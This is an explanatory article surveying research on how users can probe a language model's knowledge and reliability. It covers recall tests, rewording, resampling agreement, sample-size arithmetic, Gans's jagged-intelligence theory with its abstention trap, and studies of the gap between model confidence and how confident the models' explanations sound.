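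*Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024) defines a fact as inside a model's *knowledge boundary* if at least one wording of the prompt gives the correct answer a probability above some threshold, set at 50% or higher to exclude lucky guesses. Facts inside the boundary are *prompt-agnostic* if every wording works and *prompt-sensitive* if only some do. Because nobody can try every wording, a test can never prove that a fact is outside the boundary.

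The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes what a model's parameters hold from what a limited set of test questions has confirmed. It describes three kinds of methods for finding the boundary of a model's knowledge, which measure how much the model's answers vary, compare its confidence with its accuracy, or train small classifiers on the numbers inside the model. Most of these methods find only the boundary that the test questions reveal.

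*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to tell whether a model is unsure of the next word because it lacks knowledge or because the text allows several continuations. For example, "Vänern is the largest lake in" has one natural next word, whereas "Vänern is" has many. If a small model is unsure but a much larger one is confident, the small model probably lacks knowledge. If both are unsure, the text probably allows several continuations. Classifiers given only the small model's internal activations predicted the larger model's confidence well (an AUC above 0.9). The larger model also has gaps in its knowledge, so this method will mistake some missing knowledge for text with several possible continuations.

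The most detailed recent measurements suggest that failing to recall a stored fact is now a bigger problem than not having stored it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, without search or other tools. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the article's text up to the point where the fact appears, then having it complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. They checked whether the model could also recall the fact by asking four ordinary questions without the article, two in the direction of the original text and two in reverse.

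GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them when they had to answer immediately. With *thinking*, which lets a model generate intermediate text before its answer, they failed on only 11–12%. Rare facts were especially hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages, close to the 99.5% it had stored from the most-visited ones. But it could immediately recall only 63% of the stored facts from the least-visited pages, compared with 85% of those from the most-visited.

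The design makes the gap between storage and recall look wider than many users would find it. A model needed to succeed at only one of two tasks for a fact to count as stored, but at all four questions for it to count as recalled. A fact that the model recalled perfectly in one direction but not in the other therefore counted as not recalled. The facts also came from Wikipedia, which companies are likely to prioritise in training, and storage may be much patchier for local news or specialist manuals. Still, the results support the lesson of the poor-prompt example, that a user shouldn't assume a current model lacks an encyclopaedia fact because it gets the fact wrong.

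### Rewording and reversing the question

Rewording a question shows whether the model's answer changes when it shouldn't. The user writes several versions of the question, asks each in a new chat so that earlier answers don't become part of the prompt, and compares the results. None of the versions should contain the answer the user expects. The survey cites work in which false or irrelevant material in a prompt caused models to get facts wrong that they otherwise got right.

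Jacomy and Borra (2024), in *Measuring LLM Self-consistency*, did this on a large scale. They chose 128 people with Wikipedia pages, from Portland (Oregon), France, Japan and Ethiopia, and asked for their dates of birth. Five small changes, such as "day" for "date" or a lower-case first letter, gave 32 versions of the prompt. The researchers reduced random sampling as far as each model allowed, so nearly all the variation came from the wording. For each person, they calculated the probability that two answers picked at random would agree:

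$$\text{consistency} = \sum_i s_i^2$$

Here *s* is the share of answers giving date *i*. If 24 of the 32 versions produce one date and eight produce another, the consistency is 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%.

GPT-4 was the most consistent of the models, averaging 70.5%. Its individual answers were right 54.4% of the time, but when all 32 agreed, they were right 90.8% of the time. Part of this improvement reflects fame, since the models were much more consistent about well-known people. A user who already expects a chatbot to know more about a film star than about a local politician therefore learns less from the agreement than the two accuracy figures suggest.

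With weaker models, consistency was little evidence that an answer was correct. Falcon-7B gave the same date in all 32 versions of the prompt for 20 people, but was right about only one of them.

Calderon and colleagues compared two styles of question, one close to the source text and one more natural, and found no significant difference in 104 statistical tests. This need not contradict the birth-date results, because they compared overall performance, which stays the same if a change of wording helps with some facts and hurts with as many others. They also tested newer models. Together the two studies suggest that there is little point in searching for an ideal wording. Rewording a question is more useful for checking whether the answer changes.

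Models recall facts less reliably when a question is reversed. A model may correctly say that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail to name the band that played its first gig there. When GPT-5 had to answer without thinking first, it recalled 83% of its stored facts on direct questions and 74% on reversed ones. In multiple-choice form, however, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models, so the models could recognize answers they failed to produce. Thinking before answering also closed most of the recall gap, which fell from nine percentage points to two for GPT-5.

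A user who gets a wrong answer to a reversed question can offer options or turn on thinking before concluding that the model lacks the fact. But offering four options raises the chance of a lucky guess to 25%.

### Asking for lists until errors appear

Asking a model for a list tests many facts at once, starting with the ones it produces most readily. For *Perception of Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models through Semi-open-ended Question Answering*, Wen, Tian and colleagues asked GPT-4 for lists, such as animals unique to Australia, then asked twice for more. Across 953 questions in 32 fields, they got an average of 52 items per question. Early items, such as the red kangaroo, are usually correct, but later ones are more doubtful, such as the echidna, which also lives in New Guinea.

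The researchers treated the last quarter of each list as the doubtful part and had a model with internet access check it. About 40% of these items failed, and GPT-4 made mistakes on 83% of the questions. When GPT-4 judged such items itself, it was wrong 29% of the time.

To roughly measure how much a model knows about a topic, a user who can check the answers can ask for ten examples, keep asking for more, and note where the first false item appears. Users can compare that position between topics. However, some lists run out of true items, and a model that keeps responding to requests for more will then produce false ones however much it knows. An error at item 40 is therefore a sign of weak knowledge only if at least 40 true items exist.

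### Separating stored knowledge from fetched knowledge

None of these methods tests the model's own knowledge if the chatbot can look up the answer. To separate what the model knows from what it looks up, a user can ask the question in a new chat with web search and memory off and no files attached, then ask it again in another new chat with search on.

| Search off | Search on | Likely explanation |
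|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The model has stored the fact, or can work it out |
| Wrong | Right | The software fetched the answer |
| Right | Wrong | The fetched text was false or beside the point |
| Wrong | Wrong | The search missed the answer, or the question was unclear |

A right answer without search doesn't prove that the exact fact is in the model's parameters, because the model can sometimes infer it from related facts. Calderon and colleagues turned thinking off when they tested for storage, to make such inference less likely. A wrong answer without search is even weaker evidence that the fact is missing, since it may be stored but hard to recall. Turning search off in the product's settings is more reliable than asking the chatbot not to search. A product without that setting may search unasked, and links to sources in the reply are a sign that it did.

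For many everyday purposes, it doesn't matter whether an answer was stored or fetched. Someone who always leaves search on should probe the chatbot with search on, because that is the system they use. The difference matters when the chatbot will have to work without search, or when someone wants to generalise from one answer. A correct fetched answer about one Swedish town suggests that the software can find answers about others if somebody has published them, while a correct stored answer suggests something about what the training text covered.

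### What agreement between samples shows

The simplest way to follow up an answer is to ask the same question again in a new chat. Each reply is a new sample from the same distribution, so more replies give a better estimate of what the model tends to answer. They don't add any information about the world, so if the model's most common answer is wrong, repeating the question only makes the user more confident in that wrong answer.

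In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) measured how well agreement among a model's answers to the same question predicts that they are correct. Fifty-three members of a graduate computer science course sampled 50 answers to each of their questions from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. The figures below are for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions. "Agreement" is the share of the 50 samples that gave the most common answer.

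| Model | Average agreement | Most common answer right | Right when agreement was at least 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 76% | 40% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 52% | 64% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 79% | 58% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 48% | 52% |

GPT-4.1 agreed with itself more than the other models did, but its agreement was the weakest sign that an answer was right. A user who saw at least 40 matching answers out of 50 should have raised their estimate that the most common answer was right only from 48% to 52%. Disagreement was more informative, since the figures imply that when agreement was below 80%, the most common answer was right only about a third of the time. Some of the agreement also came from the position of the options rather than their content, so anyone who resamples a multiple-choice question should shuffle the options.

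GPT-4.1 is no longer a leading model, and GPQA's questions are far harder than most of what people ask, so a user shouldn't expect half of all consistent answers to be wrong. Ding found similar overconfidence in a smaller, exploratory check of three Claude models. For GPT-4's birth dates, where the test reworded the question instead of resampling the answer, full agreement was strong evidence that the answer was correct. How strongly agreement indicates a correct answer depends on the model and the kind of question.

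Resampling may even become less useful for catching mistakes as models get larger. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 answers to each trivia or school science question that a model had got wrong. Across nine models of different sizes, the larger ones made far fewer mistakes that varied from sample to sample, but mistakes that were the same every time did not become rarer and sometimes became slightly more common. If that pattern holds, resampling will miss a growing share of the remaining mistakes.

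Asking a different company's model is a better check, because its mistakes are partly different. Llama 3.1 70B repeated Qwen2.5-14B's mistake on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen got wrong the same way every time. But Ding found that GPT and Claude models, at least the smaller ones, chose the same wrong options more often than chance would explain.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten models as judges of other systems' answers and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. A standard formula for correlated measurements shows what this does to ten votes:

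$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho} = \frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.21} \approx 3.5$$

Agreement among ten judges therefore provides about as much evidence as agreement among three or four independent ones. The overlap was greater among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. Judging answers is a different task from recalling facts, so the number may not apply to recall. A second model's agreement is still useful evidence, as long as the user doesn't treat it as fully independent.

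### How people probe in practice

Researchers have rarely observed ordinary users trying to find out what a model knows. Most of the evidence comes from people who were trying to complete a task and had to work out why their attempt failed. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pondoc and colleagues, 2023) describes the difficulty as three gaps. Users don't know whether the model can do the task, how to word the instructions, or how to judge the result. In the Bayesian example, these gaps correspond to the starting belief, the quality of the prompt, and the ability to check the answer. A user who is unsure about all three can learn very little from a failure.

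*Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (2023) is the best-known study of non-experts. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, the researchers followed ten people building a tutorial chatbot with a tool called BotDesigner. Four were professional programmers, three were amateurs, and three had little or no programming experience. Although the tool let them test how well a prompt worked across many possible conversations, they tried ideas as they came up and struggled to make systematic progress. One obstacle the researchers identified was a tendency to overgeneralise. The sample is too small to show how common these habits are.

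*Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024) reports similar difficulties among 16 people who asked an AI assistant for help with software. Some thought it worked like a search engine and didn't seem to realise that the wording of a prompt affected the quality of the answer. One typed keywords from the task and needed several rounds of clarification. Another found prompts easy to word because the assistant "was accepting anything I typed". A program with menus rejects a command it can't carry out, but a chatbot replies to nearly everything, so users get no warning that a prompt was poor. Only two of the 16 broke the task into steps in their prompts and got what they wanted.

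Checking the answers for people doesn't solve the problem either. In *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*, Babe, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) had 120 beginning programmers at three institutions write prompts for code. The problems suited their skill level, and a computer checked whether the resulting code was correct. The programmers still struggled to write and edit prompts. They knew when an attempt had failed, but not what to change.

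Jacomy and Borra think people rarely discover a chatbot's inconsistency because ordinary use gives them no reason to look for it. Someone who wants a birth date asks once, gets a plausible answer and moves on. In Jacomy and Borra's classroom exercise, students choose a person just well known enough to have a Wikipedia page, ask a chatbot for the person's date of birth several times, and compare the answers. In April 2024, ChatGPT correctly described Jon Micah Sumrall as the singer of the band Kutless but gave a different birthday nearly every time, including dates in every year from 1977 to 1980. Wikipedia listed October 13, 1980.

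The exercise also includes an invented name, Zuhaitz Herry. ChatGPT sometimes replied that it had no information about this person, but it gave no such warning about Sumrall, though one would have helped students. An invented name is a useful control for any probe because every detail in the reply must be made up. If a chatbot describes an invented person as fluently as a real one, its fluency isn't evidence that it knows about the real one.

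Jacomy and Borra argue that seeing the dates change will correct students' mental models better than reading criticism of AI. That is plausible, since the students produce the evidence themselves. Testing it would mean asking them to predict a chatbot's answers before and after the exercise. Teachers who repeat the exercise now also need to turn off search. Even in 2024, Google's Gemini handled some names better, and pointed out that websites disagreed about a birth date or that several people shared a name.

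## How many prompts does it take to learn where a model is reliable?

One probe tests a model on one question, but a user deciding which tasks to hand over needs a *reliability map*, a picture of how likely or how large the model's errors are on each kind of task. The WordBot players in *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* had not formed an accurate one. They rated the bot's knowledge of geography and food almost equally, although 35% of its geography hints were bad, compared with 11% of its food hints. A standard calculation with these figures shows how much more the players needed to see.

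### How many hints does it take to tell two topics apart?

Medical researchers use this calculation to decide how many patients to recruit. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of bad hints in two topics, the number of hints needed from each topic is:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.2275 + 0.0979)}{0.24^2} \approx 44.3$$

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test with a 5% risk of finding a difference that isn't there. The 0.84 comes from requiring 80% *power*, the chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Rounded up, this gives 45 hints per topic, or 90 in total. A slightly different formula in *Statistical primer*, a guide to sample sizes, gives 48 per topic. WordBot's players saw at most 50 hints (ten words with up to five hints each), spread over all topics.

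Even 45 is optimistic, because the formula treats every hint as independent. Hints for the same word probably tend to be good or bad together, as they were for "Paris". With a correlation of 0.3, five hints for one word would count as only about 2.3 independent hints under the formula for correlated votes, so a player would need about 20 geography words and 20 food words.

However, a player needs less proof than a researcher. With ten independent hints from each topic, there is an 86% chance that geography produces more bad hints than food, a 9% chance of a tie, and a 5% chance that food produces more. Ten hints per topic would be enough for a reasonable guess, provided the player thought to compare those two topics and kept count.

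The required number rises quickly as the difference between topics shrinks.

| Wrong answers in the two topics | Answers needed per topic |
|---|---|
| 60% and 10% | 11 |
| 35% and 11% | 45 |
| 20% and 10% | 196 |
| 10% and 5% | 432 |
| 5% and 2% | 585 |

It therefore takes more prompts to learn where a better model is unreliable. If a chatbot is wrong 5% of the time on one topic and 2% on another, a user will probably never notice the difference from ordinary use, even though the first topic produces two and a half times as many mistakes. Even after ten correct answers in a row, a user can rule out only error rates above about 26% with 95% confidence. Ruling out error rates above 1% takes 299 correct answers in a row.

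### Known points and the gaps between them

These calculations treat each topic separately, but users also learn how reliable an AI is on one task from how it does on another. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026), an economist at the University of Toronto, offers a mathematical theory of how they might do this. A "jagged" AI does very well on one task and fails on another that looks similar. Gans derives results from assumptions about the AI and its users, and does not measure how real people learn.

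The theory places tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI knows the correct answers at scattered points on the line and estimates everything in between. For example, an AI that knows the roasting times for a 2 kg and a 4 kg turkey can estimate the time for a 3 kg one. Gans assumes that the true answers vary in a random, jerky way from one task to the next, so the estimate becomes less reliable further from a known point. For a task *x* between known points *a* and *b*, the expected squared error is:

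$$\sigma^2(x) = \frac{(x-a)(b-x)}{b-a}$$

In a gap of length 8, the expected squared error is 2 in the middle but only 0.875 at a distance of 1 from either end. In a gap of length 2, it never exceeds 0.5. The average over a gap is one sixth of the gap's length, so it is higher in longer gaps.

### Why users meet long gaps more often

Gans illustrates the next step with a bridge. The pylons are the known points, and the planks between them sag more over longer spans. Suppose the spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but a person crossing the bridge spends only 20% of the walk on short spans and 80% on long ones. Averaged over the walk, the span underfoot is:

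$$0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 8 = 6.8 \text{ metres}$$

Someone who picks a random place on the bridge is more likely to land on a long span, because long spans take up more of the bridge. Statisticians call this the *inspection paradox*. If the walker considers anything over 6 metres unsafe, the bridge would seem acceptable based on the average span of 5 metres, but not based on the average they experience.

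In general, the experienced average is the ordinary average multiplied by 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean. For the bridge, CV² is 0.36. If the known points are scattered completely at random, CV² is 1 and the experienced average is twice the ordinary one. A benchmark that asks one question per topic, regardless of the topic's size, measures something close to the ordinary average, so it will make the AI look more reliable than users find it.

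Adding known points makes an AI better, but not necessarily more even. With twice as many pylons, the spans become 1 and 4 metres and the experienced average falls to 3.4 metres, but the walker still spends 80% of the time on the longer spans. This fits the common experience that a new version is better overall but still makes surprising mistakes. A developer can also add pylons where they matter most. Adding one in the middle of each 8-metre span lowers the experienced average to 3.6 metres, almost as much as doubling the pylons everywhere.

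The bridge example assumes that users' tasks are spread evenly over the line. Real questions cluster around popular subjects, and developers have good reason to train most heavily on those. If 80% of a person's tasks fell on short spans, the experienced average would be 3.2 metres, better than the ordinary average of 5. The inspection paradox therefore doesn't prove that every user does worse than benchmarks suggest. Gans recommends weighting benchmark scores by how often people ask about each subject, which would show how the paradox affects a particular group of users.

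### What a reliability map is worth

The bridge can also show how much a user gains from knowing where the AI is reliable. Suppose handing over a task is worth 1 minus the expected squared error, and doing it without the AI is worth 0. Gans's formulas then give these results for tasks spread evenly along the bridge.

| What the user knows | What they hand over | Average gain per task |
|---|---|---|
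| Nothing about individual tasks | Everything | −0.13 |
| Which spans are short | Tasks on short spans | 0.13 |
| The expected error at every task | Tasks with an expected error below 1 | 0.24 |

A user who relied on the AI for everything would be worse off, and one who knew only this would not use it. The AI becomes useful to a user who can tell short spans from long ones. A user who can also tell where a task falls within a span gains still more, because tasks near the ends of a long span are also safe.

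Knowing where a model is reliable is less useful when the model is good at almost every task, since there are few tasks to avoid. It is most useful when the model is nearly good enough to use for everything, or when mistakes have serious consequences.

### Learning the map one probe at a time

Users can't see the known points, so they have to learn the reliability map from experience. Gans represents this learning as *Gaussian process regression*, which estimates an unknown curve from a few noisy measurements. The method starts with a guess for every point on the curve, an uncertainty for each guess, and an assumption about how closely any two points are related. Each measurement reduces the uncertainty most at the point measured, less at related points, and not at all at unrelated ones. Here the curve is that map, and each probe measures the size of the AI's error on one task.

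If *s*²(*x*) is the user's uncertainty about the AI's reliability at task *x*, then after a probe at task *x*′ it becomes:

$$s^2_{\text{new}}(x) = s^2(x) - \frac{k(x, x')^2}{k(x', x') + \sigma_n^2}$$

The function *k* is the covariance, which expresses how strongly the user thinks reliability at the two tasks is related. The noise variance, σₙ², covers luck and mistakes in checking the answer. Suppose the noise variance is 0.25 and the user's uncertainty is 1 for every task, so that *k* between two tasks is their correlation.

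| Task | Calculation | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| The probed task | 1 − 1² / 1.25 | 0.20 |
| A task with a correlation of 0.8 | 1 − 0.8² / 1.25 | 0.49 |
| A task with a correlation of 0.2 | 1 − 0.2² / 1.25 | 0.97 |

From one probe, a user learns a lot about the probed task, a fair amount about a closely related task, and almost nothing about a distant one.

The reduction depends on the correlation the user assumes, which may be wrong. The next table compares how uncertain the user thinks they are about the second task with the average squared error of their estimate.

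| Correlation assumed | True correlation | Uncertainty the user believes remains | Actual average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.49 | 1.26 |

A user who assumes a similarity of 0.8 when the true value is 0.2 moves their estimate four times as far as the probe justifies. They believe their uncertainty has halved, but their estimate is now worse than their initial guess, which had an average squared error of 1. Assuming too little similarity does less harm because the user still learns something, though less than they could.

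Experiments by Kelly and colleagues and by Biswas and colleagues suggest that people tend to make the more harmful mistake, although it would do less harm with a real system whose abilities are more closely related.

One probe in the example also provides far more information than one answer from a chatbot, because an answer that is simply right or wrong reveals little about an error rate. Suppose a chatbot's error rate averages 20% across topics, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The user's starting variance is then 0.1² = 0.01, and the noise variance of one answer is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The user would need about 64 answers on one topic to reduce their uncertainty by 80%, as the single probe did in the example.

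### How quickly can a user learn the whole map?

The most systematic way to learn is always to probe the task one is least sure about. For a user who does this, Gans proves a bound on *m*ₜ, the largest uncertainty left anywhere on the map after *t* probes:

$$m_t \le \frac{4\,\sigma_n^2\,\gamma_t}{t - t_0}$$

Here *t*₀ is the number of probes needed for the largest uncertainty to fall to the noise variance, and the bound applies after that. The term γₜ is the *maximum information gain*, the most information about the map that any *t* probes could provide.

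The proof uses the fact that a probe yields more information when the user is more uncertain about the task. In the example above, the first probe yields about 1.2 bits and a second probe of the same task only 0.4. The user always probes the task they are most uncertain about, so if they were still very uncertain about some task after many probes, every earlier probe must have yielded a lot of information. The total information cannot exceed γₜ, so the largest uncertainty has to fall.

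How fast it falls depends on how quickly γₜ grows, and therefore on how varied the tasks are. If the AI's reliability depends on one feature of a task, such as its length, a user might need to test only short, medium and long tasks. With three features and three levels of each, there are 27 combinations to test, and with ten features there are 59,049. Similarity between neighbouring combinations reduces the number of tests needed, but that number still grows as features are added.

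Gans takes the growth rates of γₜ from earlier research in machine learning. For one common choice of *k*, called the Matérn kernel, the bound shrinks roughly in proportion to:

$$t^{-2\nu/(2\nu + d)}$$

Here, *d* is the number of features and ν measures how smooth the map is, with lower values for rougher maps. With ν = 1.5, halving the bound takes about 2.5 times as many probes for one feature, four times as many for three, and 20 times as many for ten. Rougher maps require even more probes.

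An accountant who uses the same template every week could learn where a chatbot goes wrong on it, because the tasks differ in only a few ways and each result helps the accountant predict the next. Someone who asks about law, cooking and travel in no particular order would learn more slowly.

Gans's result guarantees that an ideal user's uncertainty falls at least this fast. Gans calls it a speed limit on mastery, but it does not prove that nobody can learn faster. The guarantee also does not cover users who probe only when they happen to need something. And *m*ₜ is the user's uncertainty, calculated from their own idea of which tasks are similar. Somebody who wrongly thinks that all tasks are alike will reach a low *m*ₜ after a few probes and still have a very inaccurate map.

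### The abstention trap

Probing the most uncertain task makes sense in an experiment, but not when a mistake could cost someone their job. Gans therefore also considers a cautious user, who hands over a task only if even a pessimistic estimate of the error is acceptable:

$$\mu(x) + \sqrt{\beta}\,s(x) \le q$$

Here μ is the error the user expects, *s* is the standard deviation of that estimate, β sets how cautious the user is, and *q* is the largest error they will accept. Suppose *q* is 1, the user expects an error of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and √β is 1. The pessimistic estimate is 1.3, which is above *q*, so the user does the task without the AI even though they expect to gain by handing it over.

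The user then gets no new evidence about the task and stays just as uncertain. Gans calls this the *abstention trap*, and users lose more to it when the AI improves. For example, a shop owner might ask a chatbot to read handwritten receipts, find several wrong totals, and go back to typing them in. Two versions later, the chatbot reads handwriting well, but the owner still types in the receipts. The owner uses the chatbot every day to write emails to suppliers, but better emails are little evidence that it can now read receipts.

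Gans proves that an improvement of this kind doesn't change what the user does or gains until they try a task outside the range they can learn about from experience. The proof assumes that users see results only for tasks they hand over and draw no conclusions about tasks beyond a certain distance from those they have tried. Improvements closer to the user's current tasks are easier to discover. If the chatbot became much better at reading printed invoices, which the owner already gives it, the owner might reasonably expect it to read receipts better too.

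*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (De Véricourt and Gurkan, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion with a theoretical model of an expert who supervises a machine and uses its advice to make high-stakes decisions, such as whether to perform a biopsy. The supervisor tries to make the best choice in each case and sometimes overrules the machine, which affects what they can learn about it. A biopsy shows whether the machine was right to recommend one, but if the supervisor decides against it, nobody may find out. In some situations the supervisor never finds out whether the machine is better than they are, and keeps overruling it regularly without ever ignoring it completely. The supervisor can also wrongly conclude that the machine is better, so limited feedback does not always lead to too little trust.

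Users who underrate an AI can still gain something when it improves. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) presents a theory in which workers divide limited time among projects that they complete with an AI's help. Workers who underrate the AI spend too long on each project, but a better AI still raises their output, though more slowly than it should. They benefit because they use the AI on every project, whereas Gans's cautious user avoids whole kinds of task. Overrating the AI is more dangerous, because workers who do so put too little effort into each project, and over some range a more capable AI can lower their total output.

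Experiments provide only indirect evidence about the trap, in which people avoid an AI they think is inaccurate and so don't learn when it improves. Biswas and colleagues found that people handed over fewer tasks when they believed the AI was less accurate, which the trap depends on. But their participants saw the AI's answer and the correct one even when they answered themselves, so avoiding the AI did not cut them off from evidence. Researchers could test the trap by repeating the experiment with an AI that improves at one task halfway through, and showing half the participants its answers only when they hand the task over. If the trap is real, that group should take longer to notice the improvement, and some should never notice it.

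People may also pay less attention to an AI after it seems to make a mistake. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) examined cases in which participants were at least 90% sure of one answer, saw an AI recommend the other, and barely changed their estimate. On the next task, these participants changed their estimate 10.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% in other cases. However, people who are slow to change their minds will produce more of these cases, so the comparison doesn't show that the apparent mistake caused the difference.

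The trap is weakest when testing the model takes little effort. The shop owner can give a new version of the chatbot three old receipts whose totals are already in the books, at no risk to the business. Gans's proof excludes such tests because it assumes that users learn only from tasks they hand over. It also excludes colleagues' recommendations and news reports, which can persuade someone to try again. A user who keeps a short list of failed prompts and repeats them after each major update can escape the trap for those tasks, but not for tasks they never tried.

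### When the assumptions fail

Gans's learning results assume that users can check answers and that their checking errors cancel out over many probes. But people are more likely to accept a wrong answer that sounds right than to reject a correct one. If a WordBot player recognised every bad food hint but only half of the bad geography hints, geography would seem to have 17.5% bad hints instead of 35%, and telling it apart from food would take about 450 hints per topic instead of 45. If the player recognised fewer than about a third of the bad geography hints, geography would seem more reliable than food, and seeing more hints would only make the player more confident in that mistake. Users are most likely to miss mistakes in subjects they know little about.

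The theory also attributes errors to gaps between known points, but errors can have other causes. As the work on recall showed, a model can store a fact and still fail to produce it for a particular wording. Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, trained small networks on an artificial prediction task whose correct answers were all known. The networks had a very low average error but failed badly on some specially constructed sequences. Some failures remained even when the networks received the exact intermediate values that the task depended on. Tsiokos did not test large language models, but if their mistakes have similar causes, a model's reliability may differ greatly between two tasks that look similar to a user. Success on one task would then be weaker evidence about the other than the user expects.

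Anthis and colleagues propose that people can generalise from fewer observations when a tool behaves as they expect. In Gans's terms, these people start with roughly the right idea of which tasks are similar, while others have to learn this as well as where the tool is reliable.

Gans also assumes that an update never makes the AI worse at any task. This makes the abstention trap easier to isolate, because a user who avoids a task after an update can only be missing an improvement. Real updates can introduce mistakes on tasks where users had learned to trust the system, as Bansal and colleagues found in their earlier work. If an update can do this, some caution is reasonable, and the user's old map becomes less reliable for the tasks they already hand over as well as those they avoid.

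In the earlier example, the user's uncertainty about the probed task was 0.20 after one probe. If an update changes the AI's reliability at a task by an amount with a variance of 0.30, the uncertainty rises to 0.50, and the user loses more than a third of what they learned from the probe. After an update, the shop owner who tries the old receipts again should therefore also recheck a few of the printed invoices that the chatbot has always read correctly.

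## Can users rely on the model's own account of what it knows?

A user may have to check hundreds of answers to learn where a model is reliable. Asking the model how sure it is, or noticing when its replies sound doubtful, is much easier, but this works only if the model can detect when it is likely to be wrong and its replies make this clear.

Researchers measure a model's confidence in two ways, which *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) calls *explicit* and *implicit*. An explicit method has the model state its confidence, either in words such as "I'm not sure" or as a percentage. An implicit method infers it from something else, such as the probability the model assigned to its answer. Chatbot users normally see only the text of the reply, so they can ask the model how confident it is but cannot look up the probability. Asking the same question several times, or rewording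 it, gives them a rough substitute.

### Calibration and discrimination

*Calibration* is how closely a model's confidence matches how often its answers are correct, and *discrimination* is how well its confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. A model can have either without the other. If it gets 70% of questions right and reports 70% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to check. If it reports 99% confidence in every right answer and 98% in every wrong one, it discriminates perfectly but is far too confident about its mistakes.

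The usual measure of discrimination is AUC, here the probability that a right answer has a higher confidence than a wrong one (0.5 for guessing). For calibration, researchers sort the answers into groups with similar confidence and calculate the *expected calibration error*:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m\right|$$

In group *m*, *n* is the number of answers, conf is their average confidence and acc is the share that are correct. *N* is the total number of answers. An error of zero means that average confidence matches accuracy in every group. A model that answers 60 questions with 90% confidence and gets 75% of them right, then answers 40 with 60% confidence and gets 60% right, has an error of 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.09.

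### What readers can tell from an explanation

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured both quantities for three language models and for people who read the models' explanations. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and their *model confidence* was the probability they gave to the letter they chose. GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions in a few words. The researchers then showed it each question with its own answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true" as its confidence.

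Each model also explained its answers. The researchers recruited 122 people through Prolific, who each read 40 explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. This estimate is the *human confidence*. Participants never saw the model confidence.

| Model | Calibration error of model | Calibration error of people | AUC of model | AUC of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
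| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.781 | 0.593 |

Steyvers and colleagues call the difference in calibration the *calibration gap* and the difference in discrimination the *discrimination gap*. The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, while people who saw only the explanations did little better than guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, people were also far too confident. Participants who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly were not detectably better at judging GPT-3.5's answers on it.

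The discrimination gap is a stronger finding than the calibration gap, which can depend on the choice of questions. The researchers wanted the models' confidence to range evenly from low to high, so they included many hard questions. GPT-4o mini answered 85% of a larger sample of trivia questions correctly but only 63% of those in the experiment. Someone who expected its usual accuracy would have been 22 points too confident, even if its explanations were honest. The discrimination gap avoids this problem because it is measured with AUC, which does not depend on the share of correct answers. For GPT-4o mini, the calibration gap was also small, and the model's own calibration error came mostly from too little confidence.

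Steyvers and colleagues offer two hypotheses for why a model's explanation would leave out the doubt that its probabilities contain. People prefer longer, more detailed answers, so training on their ratings may favour convincing explanations. Or the model may write an answer first and then generate whatever text fits it best. The Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence* considers a third possibility, that models sound confident because they do not recognise their mistakes. The AUCs of about 0.75 count against this as a full explanation, since the models' probabilities reflected many of the mistakes.

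### Longer explanations and doubtful wording

In a second experiment, with 179 other people, Steyvers and colleagues varied the stated confidence and length of the explanations. They had each model write that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of its answer. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The briefest replies gave only the answer and a statement of confidence, in about nine words.

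People trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than bare answers, but the extra text did not help them pick out the mistakes. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare answers, and the researchers found moderate evidence that length made no difference to it. A user who trusts a reply because it is long is therefore relying on something that did not indicate accuracy in this experiment.

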